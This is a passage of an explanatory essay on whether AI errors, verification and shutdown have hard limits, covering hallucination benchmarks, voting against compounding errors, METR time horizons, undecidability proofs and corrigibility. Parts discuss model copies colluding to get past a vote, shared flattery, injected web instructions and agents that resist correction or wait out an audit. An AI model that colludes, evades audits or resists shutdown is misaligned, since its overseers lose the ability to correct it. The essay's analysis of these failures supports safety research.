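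Press reports can blur the differences between these measures. In *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, Martindale (2026) reported that benchmarks showed Carbon was the model least likely to hallucinate, although Argon's rate was lower.

Net scores have risen quickly. When the test appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the leading models scored only slightly above zero. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best scored 13. GPT-6 Astra later scored 44. Artificial Analysis has since revised the test, so comparisons over time are rough.

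Developers' own figures can look very different. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2 per cent and, a few hours later, 2 per cent. The figure for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2 to 9.4 per cent in the same revision. OpenAI said it had corrected the numbers to give its best estimate of how the available model performs.

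Error rates of 2 per cent and 59 per cent can describe the same behaviour. Suppose a model answers 97 per cent of everyday questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59 per cent of the rest. Less than 2 per cent of its replies are then false. The lower figure is more useful to someone who asks everyday questions, and the higher one to someone whose questions go beyond what the model knows.

### Whether the models share a floor

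Argon has a hallucination rate of 4 per cent on a test where GPT-6.2 Astra has 59, so no law sets a high minimum rate for every language model. The comparison isn't perfect, because each model's rate covers only the questions it failed to answer correctly, and these differ between models. But that can hardly explain a fifteenfold difference. More likely, the developers trained their models to behave differently when uncertain, as we would expect if Kalai and colleagues are right about incentives.

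The measurements don't contradict any of the theorems. Xu and colleagues' proof sets no rate, so it is compatible with 4 per cent, 59 per cent or one in a billion. Kalai and Vempala's bound sets a rate, but for calibrated base models, and all the models in the table have had further training. The measurements count only against the popular reading of the theorems, that today's error rates are close to a fixed limit.

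The results also do not show that abstaining has no downside. Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of being right on each of 100 questions. If it answers them all, the user gets about 30 right answers and 70 wrong ones, and if it declines them all, the user gets no answers. Someone trying to remember a film title might prefer the guesses, because a wrong title is harmless and easy to check, but a nurse looking up a dose would not. No single hallucination rate is best for both, which is a good reason to let users state how confident they want a model to be before it answers.

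The statistical argument does leave one firm limit on knowledge. If a birthday isn't in the training data and can't be inferred from it, no training method can supply the date. The model has to look it up or leave the question unanswered.

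## Whether errors must build up over long tasks

An error rate that is tolerable in a single answer can ruin a job with thousands of steps. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, made this into an argument that language models are doomed. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. If every token has a probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

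(1 − e)^n

which falls towards zero as n grows. With an error rate of one in 1,000 and 10,000 steps, it is about 0.005 per cent. LeCun accepted that training can make e smaller but thought the problem would remain as long as models generate text this way.

The slides described in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* state one premise explicitly, "assuming independence of errors". The other premise is that no error can be repaired. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, names both premises and accepts the algebra, but asks whether real systems meet them. The second premise matters more. If no error can be repaired, and each step has at least a probability e of going wrong when all earlier steps went right, then the probability of success over n steps can't exceed (1 − e)^n, even if the errors aren't independent.

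### Three attempts and a vote

Suppose three copies of the system attempt each step independently, and the next step starts from the majority's answer. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies are, which has a probability of at most

3e² − 2e³

For e = 0.001, the chance that a step fails is about three in a million, so all 10,000 steps succeed about 97 per cent of the time. With five copies, they all succeed about 99.99 per cent of the time.

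The copies have to vote at every step. If three copies each did the whole job alone and voted only at the end, each would have a 0.005 per cent chance of being right, so two would almost never both be right.

This calculation assumes that nothing goes wrong in counting the votes. John von Neumann (1956), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, dropped that assumption and considered machines in which any part may fail. Suppose the part that takes the majority fails with probability ε, and each of its three inputs is independently wrong with probability η. Its output is then wrong with probability

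ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If ε is 0.001 and the inputs are wrong 1 per cent of the time, the output is wrong about 0.13 per cent of the time. Further rounds of voting bring this down to just over 0.1 per cent and keep it there, however long the machine runs. But if ε is more than one in six, the output ends up no better than a coin toss, despite the voting.

A single output can never be more reliable than the last part that produced it. Von Neumann solved this by carrying each signal on a bundle of wires and taking the value on most of them. According to Leverentz and Thomas's (2018) summary in *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms*, enough redundancy can drive the probability of error to zero.

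### The same doubt about quantum computers

Quantum computing faced a harder version of LeCun's objection in the 1990s. A qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, can be in a blend of 0 and 1, so it can drift slightly as well as flip, and small drifts add up. An unknown quantum state can't be copied, which rules out correcting errors by a simple majority vote among copies, and measuring a qubit directly disturbs it.

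Landauer complained in his 1994 retrospective that quantum computing enthusiasts had not asked what happens when the hardware is slightly imperfect. He also proposed a disclaimer for every paper in the field, which according to Slashdot's *Is quantum computing impossible* ended by warning that the scheme "probably will not work". *Quantum computing* (Preskill, 1998) discusses a further objection from the physicist Serge Haroche, that correcting errors takes extra qubits and operations, which bring errors of their own.

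Landauer's complaint was fair in 1994. A year later Peter Shor published the first quantum error-correcting code, which spreads one "logical" qubit over several physical ones and checks only how they compare. A similar code for ordinary bits stores 0 as 000 and 1 as 111, then checks whether the first two bits match and whether the last two do. If only the first pair differs, the first bit has flipped, and if both pairs differ, the middle one has. Neither check reveals whether the stored value is 0 or 1, so the quantum version doesn't disturb that value. The quantum check also turns a small drift into either no error or a complete one, which the machine can then reverse.

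A different result, the threshold theorem, answered Haroche's objection. Suppose each operation fails with probability p, and that encoding the qubits changes this to 100p², counting failures in the code's own extra operations. If p is 0.001, the code reduces the failure rate to one in 10,000. Encoding the encoded qubits again reduces it to one in a million, and a third layer reduces it to one in 10 billion. But if p is 0.02, the first layer raises the failure rate to 4 per cent and the second raises it to 16 per cent. The threshold in this example is 1 per cent, and below it a computation can be any length, given enough layers.

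Error correction requires extra hardware. In one scheme that Preskill describes, the number of physical qubits per logical qubit grows as the 2.8th power of the logarithm of the computation's length. A computation of a trillion steps would therefore need about seven times as many physical qubits per logical qubit as one of a million steps. The theorem also assumes that noise does not affect many qubits in a coordinated way, and some sceptics have argued that real noise might.

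Hardware now behaves much as the theorem predicts. Potter (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, reports tests on Helios, a Quantinuum computer that stores qubits in trapped ions. The tests used codes that can correct any one, two or three errors. Each increase in code size cut the logical error rate by a factor of about 12, down to about five in a million. Hughes (2026), in *A new record in quantum error correction*, calls this a record. In a harder test, with operations on pairs of logical qubits, the middle-sized code had an error rate of about seven in 100,000.

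At five errors per million operations, a program of a million operations would still succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. If the next size of code cut the error rate by another factor of twelve, the program would succeed about two times in three.

### Can a language model recover?

*Faith and Fate*, an early study of the compounding problem, includes a formula that allows for recovery. Suppose a correct state goes wrong at the next step with probability ε, and a wrong one returns to correct with probability c. If s is the current chance of being correct, the chance after the next step is

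(1 − ε)s + c(1 − s)

If a system has a chance ε of making an error at each step and a chance c of recovering from one, the probability that it is on track after many steps approaches c/(c + ε). With ε = 0.001 and no recovery, this limit is zero, as LeCun said. With a 1 per cent chance of recovering at each step, the probability levels off at about 91 per cent, and with a 10 per cent chance, at about 99 per cent, however long the task.

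*Faith and Fate* (2023) presents the formula as an upper limit and a reason for pessimism, because it counts only recoveries by luck, in which a wrong intermediate result happens to lead to a right one. A model that rereads its work and runs tests can have a much larger c. But c is zero for errors the model can't repair even if it notices them, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

A definition of error can also build in the premise that errors are permanent. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) measures the distance between a model's output and a reference text, and requires that adding more text never reduces this distance. A model that writes a wrong sum and then corrects it would get no credit for the correction, though most users would be satisfied with the answer.

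*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) instead disputes the assumption that every token has the same error rate. It argues that grammar and context nearly determine most tokens, and that the risk lies in a few key ones. If an answer of 10,000 tokens has 100 key tokens, each with an error rate of one in 1,000, and the rest are safe, it is correct about 90 per cent of the time. This explains why long answers can be correct, but if the number of key tokens grows in proportion to length, errors still build up, only more slowly. The stronger reply is that a model can recover from its errors.

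### A million steps without a mistake

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested voting on the Towers of Hanoi. The player of this puzzle moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take 1,048,575 moves (2^20 − 1). In earlier tests, leading models working alone had succeeded reliably only up to five or six disks, which take at most 63 moves.

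The researchers used a fresh call of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each move. Each call received the strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move, and had to return the next move and the resulting position. The system kept sampling answers until one had at least three more votes than any other. It also threw out any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since these were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

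If a wrong answer has probability e and all wrong answers agree, it wins such a race by k votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − e)/e)^k)

For e = 0.001 and a lead of three votes, the chance of a wrong step is about one in a billion, so the system should solve the whole puzzle about 99.9 per cent of the time. With a lead of two, it would do so only about 35 per cent of the time. In the experiment, the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Meyerson and colleagues show that the lead needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total cost rises only a little faster than the length of the task.

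This result refutes the claim that a system built from fallible language-model calls must fail on long tasks, but it doesn't show that the method works on most tasks people care about. The researchers supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps, each step had one right answer, and a short ordinary program can solve the puzzle. They chose the puzzle to separate carrying out a plan from devising one, and they say that extending the method to devising plans is future work.

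### Longer tasks and time horizons

For less artificial work, the best-known measure is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the time a human expert takes on tasks at which a model has a predicted 50 per cent chance of success. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* gives 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that capabilities were still rising fast and getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows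 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says their update added tasks that take people far longer. It puts the doubling time on METR's original chart at about four months.

This growth is compatible with LeCun's formula if e keeps falling, because the number of steps a model can complete half the time is roughly 0.7/e. But it contradicts the view that the formula sets a fixed ceiling on task length. If errors came at a constant rate and nothing repaired them, as the formula assumes, a model with a 16-hour horizon would be 99 per cent reliable only on tasks of up to about 14 minutes. METR doesn't report a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, including very short ones.

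Other results suggest that errors do not come at a constant rate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly changes as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. If the error rate were constant, a model that succeeds on 90 per cent of two-minute tasks would succeed on only about 21 per cent of 30-minute ones. Difficulty does increase steadily with length for tasks longer than half an hour.

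METR repeatedly gave GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If success on each attempt were a coin toss, six attempts would all have the same result on only about 3 per cent of tasks. Most of these failures therefore depend on the task rather than on random slips along the way. This counts against LeCun's assumption of independence, but it also limits voting, since running more copies doesn't help with a task the model always fails.

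The horizons are rough estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that treating the human data differently barely changes the doubling time, but that a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Real work is also messier than the tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds that, at 80 per cent success, estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times the figure OpenAI reports from its internal use and 41 times Google's.

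### Errors that every copy makes

Voting removes only the errors that copies make separately. Suppose again that each copy errs on one step in 1,000, but that all the copies share a tenth of these errors. Three-way voting over 10,000 steps then succeeds about 36 per cent of the time instead of 97, and adding more copies cannot raise that above 37. LeCun's formula gives this limit when the rate of shared errors replaces e.

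Meyerson and colleagues checked whether the model repeated its errors on the same moves. In two runs on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, it got no move wrong both times. But in the full puzzle, when they kept long or badly formatted answers, the first two votes on a move were both wrong far more often than chance would predict. Discarding those answers removed many of these double errors, but one move still took 18 rounds of voting, for no apparent reason.

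Correction also needs a way to recognise mistakes. Disk moves either match or don't, and a program passes or fails a test. Ten research plans from ten copies will all differ, so someone has to judge them. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Newer models are getting closer to an acceptable standard at designing evaluations. A weak judge can still help if it catches some errors and rarely rejects good work, but the errors it can't detect will still build up.

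For alignment, it matters which failures all copies of a model would share. The copies have identical weights and differ only in their prompts and in the random choice of tokens. If one copy overlooks an instruction in a long document, another may well notice it. But if training rewarded flattery, every copy will tend to flatter, and a vote will return the flattering answer and make it look like a consensus. A malicious instruction hidden in a web page could also mislead every copy that reads the page, although it can't directly reach a copy that checks the proposed action without seeing the page.

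Copies that shared a harmful goal might also cooperate to get past a vote. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that giving each agent one small step and little context would make collusion harder. That is plausible, but their experiment couldn't test it because moving disks gave the agents no reason to collude.

Developers could measure at least some of this overlap by putting two copies in the same situations and counting how often both misbehave. If each copy takes a forbidden action in one situation in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both would fail together in about one situation in a million. If both instead fail together in close to one in 1,000, the second copy adds almost no protection. A model from another developer might share fewer failures, but it has probably learned from much of the same text, so developers would need to measure its overlap too.

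## Verification: whether an AI system can be certified safe

A developer can estimate the risk by counting how often two copies of a model fail together, but verification would guarantee that the system is safe. Several researchers have proved that no algorithm can verify every AI system. However, a developer only needs to certify the system she plans to release, and she can design it to be easier to verify. How much these proofs matter therefore depends largely on whether anyone needs a checker that works on every possible system.

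### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, concerns properties that depend only on a program's outputs, such as never revealing a password. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it has the property. The theorem doesn't apply to facts about how a program is written, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines, which anyone can check by counting.

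The proof relies on the halting problem, as Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, show in a sketch. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program has the property. Suppose also that a program that never outputs anything lacks it, and choose any program S that has it. To find out whether a program P halts on an input i, write a new program Q that does the following with any input x:

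1. Run P on i and ignore the result.
2. Run S on x and output the result.

If P halts, Q behaves exactly like S and has the property. If P runs forever, Q never reaches the second step, so it outputs nothing and lacks the property. We could therefore use the checker's answer for Q to determine whether P halts, which no algorithm can do for every program. If programs that output nothing have the property, the same argument works with an S that lacks it.

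*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) argues that no program can always determine in advance whether an AI will harm people. The proof uses an AI that runs a program P and does something harmful if P ever finishes. This AI is harmful exactly when P halts, so a perfect predictor of harm would solve the halting problem. The paper concludes that perfect containment is also impossible, because it would require such a predictor. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses almost the same construction to prove that no algorithm can tell, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever resist correction.

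The argument that harm can't be contained is weaker than the proof that it can't always be predicted. A guard that blocks every program it can't prove harmless will never release a harmful one, although it will also block many harmless ones. A guard can also block a forbidden action when a program attempts it, which requires no prediction. Großmann cites the theorem as a limit on this kind of monitoring, and for some harms he is right. If a message will persuade someone to do something dangerous a month later, the guard has to predict that effect before letting the message through. The guard will sometimes be wrong, but its designer can choose whether it errs towards blocking or allowing.

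### Programs that engineers can prove correct

Rice's theorem rules out a single test for all programs, but engineers can still write individual programs that they can prove correct. They have done this for some demanding software, including CompCert, a compiler, which is a program that translates code written by people into machine instructions. CompCert's developers proved that the translated program behaves as the original code requires. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah tested CompCert and several other compilers on random programs. The other compilers sometimes translated code wrongly without warning, but the researchers found no such errors in the verified part of CompCert.

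The other famous example is seL4, the kernel, or core, of an operating system. In 2009 a team in Sydney completed a machine-checked proof that its code meets its specification. The proof has about 200,000 lines, compared with about 8,700 lines of code in the kernel, and took roughly 20 person-years, including work on the tools.

These programs are far smaller than a frontier model. Leading commercial developers seldom publish their models' sizes, but DeepSeek-V3, an open model from 2024, has 671 billion learned numbers, or about 77 million for every line of the kernel. Frontier models are also harder to specify. Programmers wrote each line of seL4 for a known purpose and could state precisely what each function must do. Training sets a model's numbers automatically, and nobody has a precise specification for giving good advice. An engineer could prove that the program running the model multiplies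 those numbers correctly, but the proof would not guarantee that the model's advice is good.

Melo and colleagues suggest building AI from components with proven properties and combining them only in ways that preserve those properties. Their simplest example is a network that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat. Training doesn't guarantee that the network's output will be between 0 and 1. If the designer adds a final step that replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1, the output will be in that range for every picture, however the rest of the network behaves.

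They extend the idea to alignment with a filter. Suppose a "judge" program can determine whether any output is acceptable, and every input has at least one acceptable fallback. The system runs the model, passes its output to the judge and substitutes the fallback if the judge rejects it. If the model and the judge always finish, the combined system never gives an output that the judge would reject, and proving this doesn't require understanding the model.

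The guarantee is only as reliable as the judge, and Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty. A chatbot can decline to answer, but a car on a motorway may have no fallback that is always safe. Großmann also cites a 2026 result by Sarah Ball and colleagues, who constructed models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Melo and colleagues' filter checks outputs instead, but Ball and colleagues found cases where filtering outputs is also intractable.

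Nayebi lists limiting agents to a class that can be checked as one response to undecidability, but sets it aside because he doubts developers will accept the restriction. Commercial pressure makes this forecast about developers' choices plausible, but it doesn't show that provable systems are impossible.

### The dispute over finite machines

Melo and colleagues want developers to avoid the halting problem by building systems that always stop. An ordinary neural network always stops because it performs a fixed number of calculations for each output. An agent that calls the network repeatedly may run forever, so they would add a counter that eventually ends the loop. The published version of their paper is titled *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025).

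Knowing that a program always halts isn't enough to make its safety checkable. Suppose a program takes a whole number n, runs another program P for n steps, and then outputs a forbidden word if P has finished or "fine" if it hasn't. This program halts on every input, but it is safe only if P never halts, so no algorithm can correctly judge the safety of every program of this kind. If the inputs also have a maximum length, a checker can try them all. Melo and colleagues assume fixed-length inputs in their neural-network example, and that assumption is as necessary as halting.

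Gumbau Mezquita replies with a theorem about first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and the relations between them. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can determine, for every such statement, whether it is true of all finite collections of objects.

This proof uses the halting problem too. For any program P, we can write a statement describing a grid with a row for each moment and a column for each memory cell. The first row must contain P's starting state, each later row must follow from the one before by P's rules, and some row must be a state in which P has halted. A finite grid fits this description exactly when P halts, so the statement "no grid fits this description" is true of all finite collections exactly when P never halts.

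Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all finite hardware configurations, but he accepts that a checker could in principle certify one fixed finite system by exhaustive search.

Both sides are right, but they answer different questions. Melo and colleagues' argument works for a single system with limited inputs, while Gumbau Mezquita's is about a family of finite machines with no limit on their size. If a developer sets a limit, even a memory the size of the Earth, the family contains finitely many machines and the question becomes decidable. Gumbau Mezquita says an AGI needs a guarantee that covers machines of any size because it may rewrite itself into any configuration, so his reply depends on his argument about self-modification.

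Like Rice's theorem, Trakhtenbrot's theorem still allows proofs in individual cases. Programmers can prove that a sorting routine works on lists of every length, even though no algorithm can settle every question of that form.

### Why "decidable" may mean "never finished"

Gumbau Mezquita's argument about how much computation is needed is more relevant to real models. He gives the example of chess, which has about 10^44 positions. In principle, a computer could find the best move in every position by working backwards from the final ones, but no computer could get through them all.

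Testing every input is far harder for language models. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and accepts prompts of up to a million tokens. There are 10^5,000,000 prompts of the maximum length. A machine that had tested a billion billion prompts a second since the Big Bang would by now have covered only the prompts of up to seven tokens, about the length of "How do I reset my password?" Vassilev (2025) observes in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that the Earth doesn't have the resources to test every string that fits in a real model's context window.

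Melo and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest that checking should take about 2^80 steps, not 2^1,000,000. A computer performing a billion billion steps a second would finish 2^80 steps in two weeks. But if each step tests one input, 2^80 steps cover inputs of only 80 bits, or ten characters of plain text.

Verifying a system seldom requires trying every input. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 pairs of 64-bit numbers, yet chip designers can prove that a circuit adds every pair correctly. The circuit handles each digit in much the same way, so one argument covers a vast number of cases. Nobody knows whether large trained networks are regular enough for proofs like this.

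Vassilev, who works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also offers a theorem that adversarial prompts can evade any set of guardrails. His proof considers the statement that no short program can output a given harmful prompt. For long enough prompts, this statement can be true without any checker being able to prove it. But a guardrail can block a prompt without knowing how short a program could output it. For example, a guardrail that blocked every prompt would be useless, but no prompt would evade it. The fault is in the bridge claim, because the unprovable statements are about how far a prompt can be compressed, while users care about whether it is harmful.

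### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, combines several of these limits into a trilemma. No procedure for certifying AI systems can have all three of these properties:

- **Soundness:** it never certifies a misaligned system.
- **Completeness:** it certifies every aligned system, with a guarantee that covers all inputs.
- **Tractability:** it finishes in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the system.

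An earlier version had "generality" in place of completeness and used two incompatible ideas of alignment. One part applied Rice's theorem, which requires alignment to depend only on a system's behaviour. Another part allowed two networks that behaved identically to differ in alignment. That idea is reasonable in itself, since two networks might give the same answers for different reasons, but Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it. The May 2026 version drops that part and defines alignment by behaviour throughout, so the trilemma no longer covers hidden goals that never affect what a system does.

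Agarwal's first theorem is that a sound and complete checker can't be tractable. For ordinary networks, it relies on a 2017 result by Guy Katz and colleagues about networks of "ReLU" units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such units can imitate logic gates, so a network can contain a 3-SAT problem, and finding an input that makes the network misbehave can be as hard as solving that problem. No checker can always do this in polynomial time unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most theorists think P and NP differ. The refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis was a stronger claim than this, so P and NP could still differ.

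For Turing-complete systems, which can run any program given enough memory, Agarwal uses Rice's theorem instead. Agarwal notes that deployed models with fixed context windows are not Turing-complete, so only the result about ordinary networks applies to them.

### What a checker can read

The second theorem is that a sound and tractable checker can't be complete. It is logically equivalent to the first, because both mean that no checker can be sound, complete and tractable. Agarwal presents it as a separate barrier because the proof is different. A tractable checker can try only finitely many inputs, and two systems might behave identically on all of those and differently elsewhere. If only one is aligned, the checker must either certify both, which is unsound, or reject both, which is incomplete.

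The proof assumes that the checker learns about a system only by trying inputs. But Agarwal's definition gives the checker the system itself, so it can read the code or weights. In the paper's running example, a system takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number exceeds a threshold θ. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. As Agarwal says, a checker limited to testing inputs can't always tell θ = 0.04 from θ = 0.06. But if the checker can read θ, it can just compare θ with 0.05, and that check is sound, complete and fast.

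The trilemma still holds, assuming P and NP differ, because the first theorem is enough to prove it. Agarwal's claim that the two barriers are independent holds only for outsiders who can query a model but not inspect it. They include most users and many auditors, so the second theorem is still a good reason to give auditors access to the weights.

Agarwal also trained a small network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs lie between 0.5 and 1, then tried to certify it using interval bound propagation. This method starts with a range for each input and calculates lower and upper bounds for each unit, layer by layer. The bounds are always valid but often loose. If x lies between 0 and 1, for instance, the method gives a range of −1 to 1 for x − x, which is always 0, because it treats the two terms as if they could vary independently. The method certified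 the network on regions covering up to 49 per cent of the safe area and was inconclusive on regions covering 64 per cent or more.

The second theorem doesn't apply to this method, which uses the network's weights, although Agarwal takes the result as confirmation of the gap that the theorem predicts. The observed gap comes at least partly from loose bounds. With two inputs, 32 units divide the plane into at most 529 regions, and the network's output is a linear formula within each one, so an exact checker could go through all of them quickly. The network was also right on only 95 per cent of the test grid, so it may break the rule somewhere, in which case a sound checker should not certify it on the whole area.

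### Whether each pair is achievable

Agarwal says a procedure can have any two of the three properties. That is true for networks of limited size but not for Turing-complete systems.

| Property given up | Networks of limited size | Turing-complete systems |
|---|---|---|
| Tractability | Exact solvers, which can take exponential time | Nothing works, however long it runs |
| Completeness | Interval bounds over a limited range of inputs | Certify only programs that come with a valid proof |
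| Soundness | Certify everything | Certify everything |

For Turing-complete systems, Rice's theorem rules out a sound and complete checker even with unlimited time. Agarwal illustrates soundness and completeness with a procedure that tests every fraction between 0 and 1, which would never finish and so never give a verdict. A designer of such a checker has to give up either soundness or completeness.

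Agarwal's realistic example of giving up soundness is certifying any system that scores high enough on a proxy, such as a learned reward. Agarwal calls this complete because it passes every system that meets the proxy's standard. But the paper defines completeness as passing every aligned system, and an aligned system may score badly on a proxy. This method can therefore reject aligned systems as well as certify misaligned ones.

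Completeness, the requirement that a checker never reject a safe system, is usually the least harmful one to give up. Developers have to redesign the safe systems it rejects or do without them, but those rejections don't let anything dangerous through. Many compilers already reject some harmless programs because they can't rule out certain errors. This limits the importance of Rice's theorem, which applies only to checkers that never reject a safe program. Still, a sound checker that rejected every capable model would be useless, and none of these theorems settles whether any model is both highly capable and easy enough to certify.

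Agarwal recommends that anyone making a safety claim state which property the claim gives up, what the remaining guarantee covers and what it leaves out. OpenAI, for example, reported that GPT-4 was 82 per cent less likely than its predecessor to produce disallowed content. The company measured this on its own test prompts, so the figure set no limit on what the model might do with other prompts. The advice is sound even for readers who reject half of the paper's argument.

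### Audits over a limited time

Nayebi's result about resisting correction applies to agents that may run forever. To offer a guarantee, he asks instead whether an agent will misbehave within a limited number of steps, H. He calls this question a "decidable island" and claims that a randomised audit can answer it efficiently. The audit simulates the agent many times, adds noise to protect private data and estimates how often the agent misbehaves.

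The audit doesn't establish that an agent is safe under Nayebi's definition, which requires the probability of misbehaving within H steps to be exactly zero. The audit passes any agent whose estimated rate of misbehavior is below one in four, so an agent that misbehaves in one run in ten would normally pass.

A stricter threshold wouldn't fix this. An agent could pick random values for the variables in a 3-SAT problem and misbehave only if they solve it. Its probability of misbehaving would be zero exactly when the problem has no solution. An efficient audit that could always distinguish zero from a tiny probability would therefore give a fast randomised method for 3-SAT, which most theorists think doesn't exist.

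Like random testing of a fixed program, the audit can still show that failures are rare, provided the simulation resembles real use. But it gives no information about what the agent does after step H. Nayebi considers horizons of thousands of tokens, as in current safety tests, whereas agents may now work for many hours. An agent that could tell how long the audit lasts might also wait until it was over before misbehaving.

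### Guarantees that depend on a model of the world

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more ambitious approach called Guaranteed Safe AI. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be probabilistic, such as a less than one-in-a-million chance of a forbidden outcome.

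Großmann replies that such a guarantee depends on the specification and the world model, and that an accurate model of an open and changing world is a strong assumption. He gives the example of an AI that helps a drug company design a protein interaction. The work may be harmless as far as anyone knows, but if a new pathogen later turns out to use a similar interaction, the same help could become dangerous, and no earlier world model would have included that.

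He is right, and an example shows how much this matters. Suppose the proof limits the chance of disaster to one in a million if the world model is right, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the model omits something important. Without knowing more about what it omits, we can say only that the overall chance of disaster is at most about 1 per cent. Improving the proof would hardly change that limit, but better evidence for the model could lower it a great deal.

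But every engineering proof has this weakness. The proof of the seL4 kernel assumes the processor works as its manual describes, and people still have good reason to prefer a verified kernel. The objection is much stronger for some uses of AI than for others. Engineers have well-tested models of power grids and aircraft, so a guarantee about an AI that controls one could be worth a lot. Nobody has a comparable model of how millions of people will respond to an AI's advice.

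### What AI-written proofs change

Machine-checked proofs written by AI could greatly reduce the work of verifying software. Verifying seL4 took 20 person-years, which helps explain why engineers have verified so little software. If an AI writes both a program and its proof, a small checker can confirm the proof without anyone having to trust the AI.

Verification is likely to help first with the ordinary software around a model, such as the sandbox that confines an agent or the program that decides which files it may open. These components have clear specifications, and a verified sandbox would restrict a misbehaving model even if no one understood its weights. It would not prevent harm through a permitted channel, such as bad advice in an ordinary reply.

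Making proofs easier to produce helps less when nobody can say precisely what to prove. The specification alone for the seL4 kernel runs to thousands of lines, and a person still has to check it. If the same AI writes the specification, the program and the proof, it may write a specification that is easy to satisfy, and only a careful reader would notice.

Some safety proofs may also be too long for any AI to write. An input that makes a network misbehave is a short proof that the network is dangerous, but a safe network may have no short proof of its safety. If every safe ReLU network had one that a computer could check quickly, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, and most theorists believe they differ. This is a worst-case argument, so it doesn't show that the safe networks developers train lack short proofs.

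Developers can try to avoid those cases by training networks to be easy to verify. In 2018 Sven Gowal and colleagues did this for image classifiers, using interval bounds during training so that the bounds stayed tight afterwards. Networks trained this way usually classify ordinary pictures less accurately, and their certificates guarantee only that small changes to the pixels won't change the answer. That property is far easier to define than harmless advice.

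## Corrigibility: whether a capable agent can be made to accept shutdown

A developer who can't prove that a system is safe may still hope to switch it off when it misbehaves. Several theorems suggest that this could fail, because an agent capable enough to interfere with the switch may have reasons to do so. The theorems concern agents with particular kinds of goals and preferences, and researchers disagree about whether developers are likely to build such agents.

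Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave the problem its usual form. They call an agent corrigible if it does at least four things. It tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. And it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems. The paper then studies a smaller problem, an agent with a shutdown button, whose goals should meet five requirements:

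1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to stop anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

### What shutdown should be worth to the agent

The obvious design is to reward the agent for its normal goal until someone presses the shutdown button, and for shutting down after that. The difficulty is choosing the size of the second reward.

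Suppose the normal goal is worth 10 points if the agent keeps running, and its programmers will press the button with a probability of 20 per cent. Shutting down after a press is worth s points. If the agent leaves the button alone, it expects

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × s = 8 + 0.2s

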